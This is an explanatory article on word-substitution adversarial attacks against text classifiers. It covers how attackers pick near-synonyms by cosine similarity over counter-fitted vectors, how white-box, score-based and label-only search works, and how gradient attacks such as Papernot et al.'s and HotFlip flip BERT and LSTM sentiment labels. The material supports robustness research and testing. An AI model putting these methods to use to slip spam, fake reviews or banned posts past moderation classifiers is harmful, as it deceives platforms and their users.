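# Nearest-neighbour word substitution attacks on text classifiers

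## What a text classifier sees and what an attacker may change

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed classes, such as spam and not spam. A nearest-neighbour word substitution attack makes the classifier mislabel a text by replacing a few words with others that have nearby word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The replacements should be near-synonyms, so that a person would still give the text its original label.

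*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced a software library for running such attacks, gives an example using the five-word film review "Perfect performance by the actor". A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model from Google, labelled the review positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaced "perfect", the same classifier labelled it negative with 100% confidence.

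The mistake is surprising because the text is easy. "Spotless" is about as warm a compliment to the actor as "perfect", and the other four words are the same. The classifier's confidence was also near 100% both times, so its confidence in the right answer did not show how small a change would produce a wrong one.

The altered review is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered so that the classifier changes its label although the correct label has not changed. Replacing "perfect" with "awful" would also flip the classifier's label, but the result would not be an adversarial example because the correct label would change too. TextAttack's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* also applies the term to inputs written from scratch to fool a model, and calls the altered kind "adversarial perturbations".

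### From words to a label

A text classifier computes with numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens and represents each token as a list of numbers, called a word vector or embedding. A token is a whole word in older models, but in newer ones such as BERT it is often a piece of a word, and a rare word may be split into several tokens. Training gives similar vectors to words that are used in similar ways.

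A fairly simple classifier shows the whole chain. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, keep the vectors in a table with one row per vocabulary word. For film reviews each row has 256 numbers. A recurrent network (an LSTM, for "long short-term memory") takes in the rows one after another and updates an internal state at each step. Further layers turn that state into one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities p:

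pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scores of 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative" give probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. The label is the class with the highest probability. With two classes, the label changes at 0.5, so an attacker succeeds by moving the probability just past that point. BERT also starts from vectors and ends with class probabilities, but it has a far larger middle part, which makes each token's vector depend on the tokens around it.

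Nothing in this chain forces two synonyms to have the same effect. Training rewards correct labels on the training texts. If "spotless" were rare in those texts, or common in complaints about hotel rooms, the network could easily end up treating it differently from "perfect". (That is a possible mechanism, not a diagnosis of the BERT example.)

### Why pixel attacks do not carry over

The idea of adversarial examples comes from image recognition, where the attacker has an easier time. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from the loss J, the quantity that training tries to make small and that grows as the classifier gets an image wrong. They compute the gradient of J with respect to the pixels, which tells for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Then they move every pixel by the same small step ε in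 the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Changing each pixel value in a photograph by 0.007 was enough to change the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave it. This step is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image encoding, so a person sees no difference. The proposed explanation is that tiny changes add up. If part of the network takes a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average size m, an attack with step size ε shifts that sum by ε·m·n. Because n is very large for a photograph, the shift can be large even when ε is too small to see.

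A twenty-word review can't be changed by tiny amounts the way an image can. A pixel can go from 0.500 to 0.507, but no word lies 0.7% of the way from "perfect" to "spotless". The simplest encoding represents a word as a list with a 1 at that word's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Miyato and colleagues point out that such lists do not allow infinitesimal changes, so they shift the word vectors instead. A shifted vector "does not map to any word", so no attacker could type it. They therefore propose their method as a way to train better classifiers, not as a defence.

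The obvious fix is to shift the vector and then round it to the nearest real word. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) report in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey of attacks that edit individual tokens, that these methods generally have trouble keeping the text coherent. The shifted vector may fool the classifier even though the nearest word makes no sense in the sentence.

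A reader can perceive every change to a text, even a sensible replacement. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) give this as their main reason for abandoning the image methods, adding that swapping each word for a nearby one would produce odd-looking sentences. The attacker therefore has to aim for a text with the same meaning, which is much harder to measure than a distance between pixels.

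Some papers use the image notation anyway. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) defines an adversarial text as x + Δx, where Δx is smaller than some ε, but it is unclear what adding a small Δx to "perfect" would mean. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (2022) measures the distance between two texts by the share of substituted words. This share can be counted, but it treats replacing "perfect" with "awful" the same as replacing it with "spotless".

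### The attack as a search

Let a text x consist of the words w₁, …, wₙ, and let f(x) be the label that the target classifier, the one under attack, gives it. For each word the attacker draws up a candidate set C(wᵢ) of neighbours to try. The attack is then a search for a text

x′ = (w₁′, …, wₙ′), with every wᵢ′ in {wᵢ} ∪ C(wᵢ), such that f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The attacker can keep each word or swap it for one of its candidates, and needs to find only one combination that changes the label. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) uses the same set of texts for the defender's problem, which is to prove that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the set.

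The set of possible texts is very large. Alzantot and colleagues start from the eight nearest neighbours of a word. If all twenty words of a short review had eight usable neighbours, there would be 9²⁰ possible texts, or about 10¹⁹, counting the original word as an option at each position. Real sets are smaller, because attackers leave words like "the" alone and many words have few close neighbours, but for most texts there are still too many possibilities to try them all.

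*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019), which introduced the TextFooler attack, adds a second condition, Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε, where Sim scores the similarity of two whole texts and ε is now the lowest score the attacker will accept. This condition is a substitute for requiring that the correct label stay the same, which no formula can check. A text can meet the threshold even though its meaning has changed, and only human readers can determine how often that happens.

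"Nearest" also needs a definition. Many attacks use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² · √Σvᵢ²)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The alternative is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the two points. The two measures can pick different nearest neighbours. For example, the cosine similarity of u = (1, 2) is 10/10 = 1 with (2, 4) and 4/5 = 0.8 with (2, 1), so (2, 4) is nearer by cosine. But (2, 1) is nearer by Euclidean distance, at 1.41 against 2.24. Jin and colleagues use cosine similarity and Alzantot and colleagues use Euclidean distance, both on vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. In both attacks, the attacker supplies the vectors used to find candidates, so two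 words can be close neighbours in those vectors and still affect the target classifier quite differently.

### Four choices

Morris and colleagues divide attacks into a goal, a way of changing the text, a set of constraints and a search method. Roth and colleagues classify the literature the same way and note that many attacks differ in only one component. When the goal is only a different label, an attacker who replaces words must decide which word to replace, which candidates to consider, which filters the candidates must pass, and in what order to search.

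In "Perfect performance by the actor", an attacker would normally leave "by" and "the" alone, since replacing such words tends to break the grammar. That leaves "perfect", "performance" and "actor". One way to choose among them is to delete each in turn and measure how far the probability of "positive" falls. Choosing at random takes less computation but is cruder. The candidates to replace "perfect" would be its nearest neighbours in the vector space, though a thesaurus or a language model could also supply them. A part-of-speech filter would then remove "perfection", because it is a noun and "perfect" is an adjective, and a sentence-similarity filter would remove any candidate that moves the whole text too far from the original.

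The search method matters most when one replacement is not enough to fool the classifier. A greedy search makes the best available replacement, keeps it and moves on to another word. It is quick, but it can get stuck with a poor early choice. Beam search keeps several partly altered texts at each step, and a genetic algorithm combines altered texts over many rounds. Wider searches usually find more adversarial examples but need more calls to the classifier.

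The filters complicate comparisons between attacks more than the other three do. Loose filters leave more candidates, so the attack succeeds more often but produces worse text. Roth and colleagues conclude that one cannot rank attacks by success rate when their constraints differ.

### What the attacker can observe

With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's parameters and can compute gradients. From one backward pass, the attacker can estimate how much each possible replacement would raise the loss. HotFlip, a typical white-box attack according to *destroR* (2025), picks its replacements this way. The estimate relies on the loss changing almost linearly between one word's vector and another's, so a careful attacker checks the best few replacements by running the classifier on them.

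An attacker with score access can only submit texts and read the class probabilities. Each submission is a query. If replacing a word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.80, the label stays the same, but the attacker learns that the word is worth pursuing.

An attacker with label-only access doesn't get that clue, because the classifier returns "positive" in both cases. *TextHacker* (2022) is an attack for this setting. The term "black-box" covers both score access and label-only access, although attacks are much harder with only labels. An attacker without white-box access can also train a substitute model on similar data and use its gradients to guide the attack.

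### Measures of success

Suppose that a classifier labels 90 of 100 test texts correctly, and that an attack flips 72 of those 90. The attack success rate is 72/90, or 80%. The ten texts that the classifier already got wrong do not count, since there was nothing left to attack. After the attack 18 texts still have the right label, so the after-attack accuracy is 18%. The two figures are linked:

after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

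A weaker classifier that starts at 60% accuracy falls to 12% under the same attack success rate. Low after-attack accuracy can therefore reflect a weak classifier as well as a strong attack.

TextAttack's documentation gives the results of running an attack that misspells words on 200 short film reviews. The classifier got 157 reviews right, and the attack flipped 128 of them, a success rate of 81.5%. This left the classifier with an accuracy of 14.5%. On average, the attack changed 15.5% of the words in a review, or about three words out of nineteen, and needed 32.7 queries.

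An attack's success rate should be reported with the share of words changed and the number of queries. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) cut one classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, a success rate of about 92%, with a genetic search that needs only the model's output scores. Their attack changed nearly twice as many words as a rival attack that left the accuracy at 27.6%. The share of words changed can also mislead, because it depends on the length of the text. Swapping "perfect" for "spotless" changes 20% of a five-word review and well under 1% of a long one.

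### Who runs such attacks

Spammers were altering words to get past learned filters long before anyone used word vectors to do it. In January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed at the MIT Spam Conference that one learned filter could be used to find words that would get a message past another. Spammers also misspelled words that would have marked their messages as spam. Neither trick needs synonyms, and a spammer has little reason to care whether the result reads well. Careful substitution suits attackers whose text must still persuade a human reader, such as the writer of a fake review or of a post that a moderation system would remove. Singh and colleagues add the case of investors who trade on automated sentiment readings, where a wrong label could prompt a bad purchase or sale.

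It is unclear how often anyone attacks a working system in this way. Roth and colleagues list spam filters, reviews, fact-checking and content moderation among the realistic settings, and criticize most papers for making assumptions that match none of them. An outside attacker may see only whether a post stayed up, and may lose their account after a few dozen attempts.

Developers who test their own classifiers don't face these limits. They have the parameters, can send as many queries as they can pay for, and can examine the failures before someone else finds them. Morris and colleagues built their library largely to help developers compare attacks on the same models and data, and train on the altered texts. Larger models still need this testing, since Bouri and colleagues cite recent work in which adversarial changes also affect large language models used as classifiers.

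## Choosing the neighbour by cosine similarity and counter-fitted vectors

To find the neighbours of "perfect", an attacker compares its vector with the vector of every other word in the vocabulary and keeps the closest few. The result depends on both the measure of closeness and the vectors, but the vectors matter more, because vectors that place opposites close together give bad candidates whichever measure the attacker uses.

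### Why cosine ignores length

Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, usually on the grounds that length partly reflects how often a word occurs, which has little to do with its meaning. *Using natural language processing techniques to extract information* (2019), a study of texts about explosives and other energetic materials, reports that length depended on word frequency in its own vectors and describes this as common.

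The vectors u = (3, 4), v = (6, 8) and w = (4, 3) have lengths 5, 10 and 5, and v is twice u.

cos(u, v) = (18 + 32) / (5 · 10) = 1.00

cos(u, w) = (12 + 12) / (5 · 5) = 0.96

The nearest neighbour of u is v by cosine similarity but w by Euclidean distance, since w is 1.41 from u and v is 5 from it. If v is longer only because its word is more common, cosine similarity gives the better answer.

The squared distance between any two vectors splits into a part for length and a part for direction:

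‖u − v‖² = (‖u‖ − ‖v‖)² + 2‖u‖‖v‖(1 − cos(u, v))

For u and v this is 25 + 0, so the distance of 5 comes entirely from the difference in length. For u and w it is 0 + 2, so the distance comes entirely from the angle.

Cosine also produces fewer hubs, which are words that appear among the nearest neighbours of very many other words without being relevant to them. In a table with many hubs, an attacker would keep getting the same few useless candidates. *Using natural language processing techniques to extract information* adds that cosine reduces the influence of word frequency but does not remove it.

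### When the two measures agree

If every vector has length 1, the length part of the formula is zero and the rest simplifies:

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v)

When all vectors have length 1, Euclidean distance falls as cosine similarity rises, so both measures rank neighbours in the same order. Scaling the three example vectors to length 1 turns u and v into the same point, (0.6, 0.8), and w into (0.8, 0.6). The nearest neighbour of u is now v by Euclidean distance as well. The squared distance from u to w is 2 − 2 · 0.96 = 0.08, where 0.96 is their cosine similarity.

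On vectors of length 1, a word has the same eight nearest neighbours under cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. This may be why Alzantot and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement from cosine and used Euclidean distance in their attack.

Their attack also discards any neighbour at a distance above 0.5. How strict this limit is depends on whether 0.5 is the distance or its square. For vectors of length 1, a distance of 0.5 requires a cosine of at least 0.875, an angle of at most about 29 degrees. A squared distance of 0.5 requires a cosine of only 0.75, or about 41 degrees, so it lets in more words.

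The TextAttack library's version of the attack limits the squared distance between word vectors. The settings that Morris and colleagues print for it include a "max_mse_dist" of 0.5, and TextAttack's source code computes this quantity by summing the squared differences between two vectors without taking a square root. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a threshold of 0.75 for the same attack and calls it a minimum "cosine distance", but it only makes sense as a minimum similarity. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so a similarity of 0.75 corresponds exactly to a squared distance of 2 − 2 · 0.75 = 0.5. This match is good evidence that the vectors have length 1, though neither the code nor the papers state it.

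The original attack is less certain, because Alzantot and colleagues mention only Euclidean distance. OpenAttack, another library of text attacks, also has a default limit of 0.5 for this kind of vector and describes it as Euclidean. If that description is accurate, the limit corresponds to a cosine of 0.875 for vectors of length 1. Two researchers who both set the limit to 0.5 could therefore be searching different candidate sets.

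### Opposites as neighbours

GloVe is a widely used set of word vectors trained on counts of which words occur near each other. Like most word vectors, it relies on the distributional hypothesis, the assumption that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. But opposites also appear in similar contexts. "Expensive" and "inexpensive" can both complete the sentence "The hotel was...", and almost any other context that fits one fits the other.

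*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) shows the effect on three words. It also shows their neighbours after counter-fitting, the paper's method for adjusting the vectors.

| Word | Neighbours in plain GloVe | Neighbours after counter-fitting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
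| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

The nearest neighbour of "east" in plain GloVe is "west". An attacker using these vectors on a complaint about an expensive hotel might replace "expensive" with "inexpensive". If the classifier's label then changed, the new label would be correct, but a program that only counts changed labels would record a successful attack.

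The training text gives "east" and "west" very similar vectors, so they are close under any reasonable measure, and switching between cosine and Euclidean distance can't separate them. The information that they are opposites has to come from a source other than the training text.

### How counter-fitting works

In counter-fitting, Mrkšić and colleagues use lists of known synonyms and antonyms to adjust trained word vectors, without any new training on text. They define the distance between two words as d = 1 − cos, so d is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles. The method moves the vectors to minimise the sum of three penalties.

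Antonym Repel pushes opposites apart. For each pair (u, w) in the antonym list A, it adds

max(0, δ − d(u′, w′)), with δ = 1,

where u′ and w′ are the new vectors. Two antonyms with a cosine of 0.7 have a distance of 0.3 and cost 0.7. The cost reaches zero once they are at right angles, and pushing them further apart earns nothing.

Synonym Attract pulls synonyms together. For each pair in the synonym list S, it adds

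max(0, d(u′, w′) − γ), with γ = 0.

Two synonyms with a cosine of 0.7 cost 0.3, and only vectors that point in exactly the same direction cost nothing.

Vector Space Preservation protects what the original vectors had learned from text. For every word i and every word j that was originally close to it, it adds

max(0, d(vᵢ′, vⱼ′) − d(vᵢ, vⱼ)).

Two words count as close if their cosine distance is at most 0.2, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The penalty applies only when two close words move further apart than they were originally. Mrkšić and colleagues found little difference in quality when they set the distance limit anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4.

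They gave the three costs equal weight and minimised the total by gradient descent, passing over the data 20 times. This took less than two minutes on a laptop.

PPDB 2.0, a large database of paraphrases, supplied all the synonym pairs and some of the antonym pairs. WordNet, a dictionary-like database compiled by hand, supplied the rest of the antonym pairs. Together they gave 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of the 76,427 most frequent words in a collection of film and television subtitles.

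The 31,828 synonym pairs could cover at most 63,656 words, even if no word appeared twice, so at least one word in six had no listed synonym. The neighbours of such a word after counter-fitting depend on the original vectors and on how the words around it moved. An attacker who takes its eight nearest neighbours still gets eight words, unless a distance limit removes them.

### How much it improves the vectors

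Mrkšić and colleagues tested counter-fitted vectors on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs rated for similarity of meaning by people who were told to ignore mere association. The score is Spearman's rank correlation between the human ranking of the pairs and the ranking by the vectors, where 1 means the two orders are identical. Counter-fitting raised the score from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe vectors, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for Paragram-SL999 vectors, which their developers had already trained on paraphrases.

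They repeated the test with parts of the word lists, which gives an idea of where the gains come from:

| Word pairs used | GloVe | Paragram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| PPDB antonyms | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| PPDB synonyms | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| WordNet antonyms | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| WordNet antonyms and PPDB synonyms | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.74 |

WordNet's antonyms alone accounted for 0.11 of GloVe's 0.17 improvement and all of Paragram's. An earlier method called retrofitting, which only pulls similar words together, brought GloVe to 0.53 but left Paragram slightly worse, at 0.68. Paragram had already learned from paraphrases, so more synonyms added little.

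A score of 0.74 is slightly below human performance. Individual annotators' rankings had an average correlation of 0.78 with the combined human ranking. Their average correlation with each other was 0.67, which most earlier work had treated as the ceiling.

Some of the remaining errors matter to an attacker. Mrkšić and colleagues list 17 pairs that the original Paragram vectors had badly misranked, and counter-fitting repaired eight of them. "Sunset" and "sunrise" no longer ranked as near-synonyms, nor did "north" and "south", but "groom" and "bride" were still too close, as were "dinner" and "breakfast". Five of the eight repaired pairs were in neither word list, so the method also improves pairs that nobody had labelled.

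Mrkšić and colleagues developed counter-fitting for dialogue systems rather than attacks, to help them recognise that a user who asks for somewhere "pricey" wants an expensive restaurant. Counter-fitting GloVe vectors raised a system's score for tracking what users wanted from 72.5 to 73.4 for restaurants and from 60.9 to 62.8 for tourist information. For each set of vectors, they tried several limits on how near a neighbour had to be and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of dialogues, but an attacker has no comparable score for choosing a limit.

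Alzantot and colleagues describe the vectors in their attack as counter-fitted GloVe. The TextAttack library has a function named for counter-fitted GloVe, but it loads its vectors from "paragram.npy" in a folder called "paragramcf". If the file names are accurate, the library's version of the attack draws candidates from counter-fitted Paragram, which scored 0.74 on SimLex-999 against 0.58 for counter-fitted GloVe. The difference in vectors alone could change how often the attack succeeds.

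### One vector for several senses

Both sets of vectors have only one vector per word, even when the word has several meanings. *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) lists the nearest counter-fitted neighbours of "bad" as "inclement", "mala" (a Spanish word), "naughty", "rotten" and "amiss". "Inclement" can describe bad weather and "naughty" a bad child, but "an inclement film" is nonsense and "a naughty film" means a risqué film rather than a poor one. The neighbours of "delicious", which has essentially one meaning, are much better: "yummy", "scrumptious", "appetizing", "tasty" and "delectable".

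Kuleshov and colleagues found that their own attack on a fake-news classifier sometimes chose words with the wrong meaning. In a headline about a group claiming responsibility for a shooting, the attack replaced "shooting" with "filming", which is a synonym only when "shooting" refers to making a film. In another version of the headline, it replaced the verb "claim" with "petition". They attribute both errors to words having multiple senses. The attack also replaced "shooting" with "ceasefire", which they attribute to the vectors, since no sense of "shooting" means "ceasefire".

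A part-of-speech filter might not catch any of these, because each replacement can have the same part of speech as the word it replaces. Counter-fitting doesn't help either, because its lists contain pairs of words rather than pairs of senses. Mrkšić and colleagues treated two words as antonyms if any of their senses were opposed, so a single opposed sense is enough to push the words apart in every context.

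Some neighbours are related words that don't fit the sentence. The two nearest neighbours of "enjoy" are "enjoying" and "enjoys", and either would normally break the grammar. "Afford" is still among the neighbours of "expensive". A grammar filter has to remove these candidates, because their vectors are close to those of the original words.

### Neighbours among word pieces

A newer language model has its own table of vectors, with one row per token rather than per word. An attacker with white-box access could use that table directly, but its nearest neighbours are quite different from those among word vectors.

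Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, lists the 40 tokens closest by cosine to "piece" in Gemma 2, a language model from Google. He wanted replacement words to test how the model processes "a piece of cake", not to attack a classifier. The list starts with "piece" itself, and the two most suitable candidates, "chunk" and "slice", come 29th and 39th, with cosines of 0.32 and 0.28.

Most of the words ranked above them are variants of "piece" or translations of it. The closest is "piece" without a leading space, at 0.80, followed by "pieces" at 0.76 and "Piece" at 0.75. Further down are Spanish "pieza" (0.53), Italian "pezzo" (0.45), French "morceau" (0.42) and German "Stück" (0.40). "Peace", which only sounds like "piece", ranks above "slice".

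A cosine limit chosen for one table therefore doesn't carry over to another. In this table, a limit of 0.75 would allow only "piece" without its space and the plural "pieces", with "Piece" just short at 0.749. A limit low enough to admit "slice" would also admit "peace" and many foreign words.

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, finds similar groupings in the output table, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. He applied singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a table of numbers, and listed the 20 tokens that scored highest on each direction. In Gemma-2-2B, the tightest group was English words in pre-nineteenth-century spelling, with the long s, and the average cosine between its members was 0.88. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, several of the tightest groups were Korean characters that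 shared a script but not a meaning.

An attacker can avoid the problem by looking up neighbours in a separate table of whole words. TextFooler does this when it attacks BERT, even though BERT takes word pieces as input.

### Criticism of cosine itself

BERT gives "bad" different vectors in "bad weather" and "bad child", which should help with words that have multiple senses. But in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosine between such vectors understates the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgements, even after controlling for multiple meanings. They suspect that frequent and rare words are arranged differently in the vector space, and give a formal argument for the two-dimensional case.

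Zhou and colleagues tested only BERT's vectors, but tables with one vector per word may have the same bias. If they do, an attack with a fixed cosine limit would reject some good synonyms of common words.

Word frequency still affects cosine similarity, even though cosine removes vector length. One explanation is that dividing by length corrects too much. If frequent words have very long vectors but their dot products do not grow to match, the division makes their similarity too small. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022), a survey that found cosine to be the most popular measure among the papers it covered, describes a remedy that discounts the length of a frequent word's vector before the division, which raises the score. According to the survey, the researchers who proposed this showed that it corrects the underestimate.

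*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) proposes replacing cosine with a measure that gives a perfect score whenever the coordinates of both vectors rise and fall in the same order. Cosine gives a perfect score only when one vector is a positive multiple of the other, so (1, 2, 3) and (1, 4, 9) have a cosine of 0.97 but would count as perfectly similar under the new measure. The paper reports better results than cosine across several models on standard tests of sentence similarity. Those tests compare whole sentences, so they don't establish that the new measure would find better synonyms for a single word.

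*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) raises a more basic objection. It argues that the cosines between learned vectors can be arbitrary. This happens when training constrains only the dot products between two tables of vectors, such as one for words and one for contexts. For example, two words with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If the first coordinate of every word is multiplied by 3 and the first coordinate of every context is divided by 3, all the dot products between words and contexts stay the same, so the model makes the same predictions. But the two words now have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is 0.8. The paper attributes the problem to this freedom in the vectors rather than to cosine itself. Its result concerns certain linear models, so it is a reason to be cautious about GloVe but doesn't show that GloVe has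 this fault.

Miyashita accepts that cosine is an imperfect measure of meaning in general but defends it for output tables. The model scores each token by the dot product of its internal state and that token's row, so two rows that point the same way give high scores for the same internal states. He takes this to mean that the model treats the tokens as interchangeable. The defence is incomplete because the dot product also depends on the row's length, and a row twice as long in the same direction gives twice the score for the same state.

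The objection that cosine similarity is arbitrary applies less to counter-fitted vectors. Counter-fitting minimises three costs that are all defined using cosine, so stretching one coordinate would generally change the total cost, and the method would favour the version with the lower cost. However, one of these costs, Vector Space Preservation, keeps nearby words close to their original distances, so any arbitrariness in those distances carries over into the attacker's candidate set.

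## The 2016 attack on a film-review classifier that follows the gradient

Counter-fitted vectors let an attacker find synonyms without knowing anything about the target classifier. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) instead used the classifier's own vectors and gradients to find damaging words, which did not have to be synonyms of the words they replaced.

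Papernot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that labelled film reviews positive or negative, and they assumed the attacker had white-box access to it. Its dictionary had 10,000 common words and one entry for all other words, and each entry had a vector of 128 numbers. The network averaged the LSTM's output over the whole review before computing the two class scores. They trained it on a little over 2,000 reviews and kept 500 for testing.

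### From a derivative to a word

The attacker needs to know how the score of the current label responds to each number in each word vector. A recurrent network feeds its state back into itself, which complicates the calculation, so Papernot and colleagues write the network out as a long chain with one copy per word and apply the chain rule along it. The rest of the attack is a loop:

1. Pick a word in the review, with vector e.
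2. Take the derivative of the current label's score s with respect to each of the 128 numbers in e, and keep only the signs.
3. Find the dictionary word whose vector z comes closest to satisfying sgn(e − z) = sgn(∂s/∂e) in every coordinate.
4. Put that word in place of the original. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise go back to step 1.

If the derivative for one coordinate is positive, raising that coordinate would raise the score of the current label, so the attacker wants a replacement with a lower value there. For such a replacement, e − z is also positive, which is why the signs of e − z and the derivative should match.

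The published algorithm does not specify how to pick the word in step 1. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019) describe the choice as random. The published algorithm also keeps using derivatives from the original review, which become less accurate as the loop changes more words.

Step 3 compares only signs, so a word can match perfectly whether it lies a short or a long way in the harmful direction. The best match may also be only approximate. If signs agreed only by chance, a dictionary word would match on 64 of the 128 coordinates on average, and the best of 10,000 words would match on about 86, or two thirds.

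### "I" becomes "Excellent"

Papernot and colleagues changed the classifier's label for every training review by replacing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words, or about 13%. The number of words replaced is a better guide to the classifier's fragility than the 100% success rate, because the loop has no filter and no limit on the number of changes. An attacker can keep substituting favourable words until even a hostile review scores as positive.

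The classifier had seen all of these texts in training. Before the attack it labelled 100% of them correctly but only 78.21% of the test reviews, so it had partly memorised its training set. Papernot and colleagues report no attack on the test reviews, so comparing their figure of 9.18 words with figures from attacks on unseen texts would be unsafe.

In one negative review, the attack replaced the opening "I" with "Excellent". The result was "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", which the classifier labelled positive.

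"Excellent" is not a neighbour of "I" in any useful sense. Papernot and colleagues note that their algorithm inserts words with highly positive connotations, and they leave grammar and meaning to future work. A reader can still tell that this reviewer disliked the film, but some readers might not be able to after nine such replacements in a longer review. The paper reports no test with human readers.

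### Three ways to pick a word

Later papers often wrongly describe this attack as a search for neighbours, though it matches signs and doesn't use distance. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, cites it for shifting a vector and then looking up the closest word. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, describe it as replacing words with their neighbours.

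Let e be the vector of the original word, e′ the vector of a candidate, and g the gradient of the loss J with respect to e. An attacker could choose any of these:

- the neighbour of the original word, which minimises ‖e′ − e‖
- the neighbour of a shifted vector, which minimises ‖e′ − (e + t·g/‖g‖)‖ for a step of length t
- the word with the largest first-order estimate, (e′ − e)·g

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the first-order estimate J(e′) ≈ J(e) + (e′ − e)·g. A single backward pass gives this estimate for every possible swap, whereas measuring the real losses for a twenty-word review and a 10,000-word dictionary would take about 200,000 runs.

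A small example with invented vectors shows how the choices can differ. A classifier has labelled a review positive, and the attacker wants to replace "good", which has the vector (2, 2). The gradient of the loss is g = (4, 3), which has length 5, so a step of length 1 in that direction leads to (2.8, 2.6).

| Word | Vector | Distance from "good" | Distance from shifted vector | First-order estimate | Harmful signs matched |
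| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good | (2, 2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | none |
| decent | (1.7, 2.4) | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| okay | (3.2, 1.9) | 1.20 | 0.81 | 4.5 | 1 of 2 |
| dull | (3, 5) | 3.16 | 2.41 | 13 | 2 of 2 |
| refund | (8, 0) | 6.32 | 5.81 | 18 | 1 of 2 |

Papernot and colleagues' rule picks "dull" because it is the only word on the harmful side of "good" in both coordinates. The nearest neighbour of "good" is "decent", the word nearest to the shifted vector is "okay", and the word with the largest first-order estimate is "refund".

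"Decent" would be the best synonym, but its estimate is 0, so the swap should barely affect the loss. "Refund" looks the most damaging, but it is also the furthest from "good", and a straight-line approximation is least reliable over long distances.

### Why rounding returns the wrong word

The word nearest to the shifted vector depends on the length of the step. Write d for e′ − e and θ for the angle between d and g. The squared distance from the shifted vector to a candidate is then

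‖d‖² − 2t‖d‖cos θ + t²

For the original word d is 0, so its squared distance is t². If cos θ is positive, a candidate beats the original word only when

t > ‖d‖ / (2 cos θ)

and if cos θ is zero or negative it never does.

In the example, "okay" becomes a nearer neighbour than "good" at a step of about 0.81. With a step of 0.5, the attacker computes a gradient but still gets "good" back. A step of 3 gives "dull" and a step of 20 gives "refund". As the step grows, the middle term outweighs ‖d‖², so a very long step always gives the word with the largest first-order estimate.

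Real word vectors make this worse because they have hundreds of dimensions. In 256 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 0.06, positive or negative. A candidate whose direction from the original word has a cosine of 0.06 with the step can replace that word only if the step is at least about eight times as long as the distance between the two words. A step that long moves the vector so far that an unrelated word may well be closer to it than the candidate is.

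Barham and Feizi saw the short-step case when they compared several ways of shifting vectors during gradient-guided adversarial training. With the settings that trained the best classifiers, the shifted vectors tended to lie closer to the original word than to any other. One setting had a total step of 5.0 for a whole review of about 240 words. Spread evenly, that step would move each word by 5/√240, or about 0.32.

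### Projecting every word

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, based an attack on this kind of rounding, which they call nearest neighbour search and others call projection. They shifted the word vectors using one of two methods from image recognition, then looked up the nearest words. The methods were a gradient step and DeepFool, which repeatedly looks for the shortest way across the boundary between two classes.

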